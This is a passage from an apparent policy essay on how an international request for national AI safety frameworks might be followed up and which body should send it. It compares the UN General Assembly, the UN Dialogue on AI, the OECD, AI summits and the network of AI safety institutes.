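This clause should gain support among developing countries, whose governments have put capacity-building ahead of safety. If we assume a cost of 400,000 dollars per country, donors would pay 36 million dollars to help 90 countries. Donors have committed about the same amount since 2017 to help states apply FAO's treaty and related texts on illegal fishing.

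> **7.** If a state has no framework one year after the deadline, the secretariat should ask it for a written explanation and publish the reply, or note that none came. After another year, reviewers should publish their own assessment of the state's arrangements, based on public documents.

A government faces no consequences for leaving FAO's questionnaire blank. Under the specimen request, others can still assess a government that doesn't respond, so it has to respond if it wants to influence what they write.

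Some governments would call this interference, but the clause contains no penalty. Adding trade restrictions would put more pressure on unwilling states, but the text would no longer be just a request, and the states that most need persuading would have good reason to vote against it.

### Who should send the request?

The sender determines which states the request reaches and whether anyone has the staff to follow it up.

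| Sender | Whom it reaches | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN General Assembly | All 193 members | Can address every state | Deep divisions over the UN's role in AI |
| UN Dialogue on AI | All UN members, with companies and others | Can discuss a draft and host reviews | Doesn't negotiate texts; uncertain future |
| OECD | 47 adherents to its AI Recommendation | Long experience with peer review | China is not an adherent |
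| AI summit | Whoever attends and endorses the text | The United States and China both endorsed the last declaration | No permanent staff; priorities change with the host |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Institutes from ten members | Knows how to test models | Can't speak for governments |

The General Assembly was far more united on AI in March 2024 than in November 2026. In March 2024, China co-sponsored the American proposal for the Assembly's first AI resolution, according to DW's *UN General Assembly adopts first AI resolution* (2024). EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that by November 2026 the United States and the EU were both objecting to the committee draft on AI governance. It gives 47 abstentions in the committee vote, while Russian media gave 42.

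States could use the UN Dialogue to prepare the request. Camelli and de Mooij suggest two years of consultations and drafting, ending with a negotiated text that goes to the Assembly. But the Dialogue received no new money from the UN's regular budget, and Tanner and colleagues report that its present mandate covers only one more meeting. A government that agreed to a review there in 2029 couldn't be sure the Dialogue would still exist.

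The OECD has the most useful experience, since its members have reviewed one another's efforts against bribery for over two decades. It could ask for national AI safety frameworks when it next revises its AI Recommendation, which the United States already supports. But China would have no say in the text and little reason to follow it.

A summit could act faster, and its text might reach both countries. The climate conferences show that a series of meetings can produce major agreements, though it can take a long time. Tech Policy Press' *After Paris What Future AI Summits Must Learn from Climate Change* describes how the first conference, in Berlin, led to the binding Kyoto Protocol within two years. Later conferences produced road maps and non-binding declarations before governments reached the Paris Agreement. The climate conferences also had the support of a treaty and a permanent secretariat.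 AI summits have neither, so another organisation would have to keep the register.

The safety institutes' network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, completed its first guidance on good testing practice in July 2026, so it could help governments decide what to test for and what counts as failing. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (AI Security Institute, 2026) lists its members as Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China and most developing countries are outside the network and might distrust tests they had no part in writing. Finlay (2026), who heads Partnership on AI, proposes in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* linking the institutes' work with the UN's scientific panel,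 which could make the tests more widely acceptable.

China and the United States are also building their own groups. According to Tanner and colleagues, the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement on AI and growth in June 2026, and 29 countries signed an agreement the next month to set up a China-led World AI Cooperation Organization. Either group could ask its members for frameworks, but Washington and Beijing would not both accept the request as neutral.

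The two versions of the framework suit different senders. The General Assembly suits the basic version, because every state needs a contact and a plan for incidents, and because American companies would be asked to do little beyond reporting. For the full version, a summit declaration that the United States and China both endorse would be more useful than an Assembly resolution that either of them opposes. Splitting the request would make it easier for the two countries to ignore the more demanding part, but they could also ignore that part of a single text.
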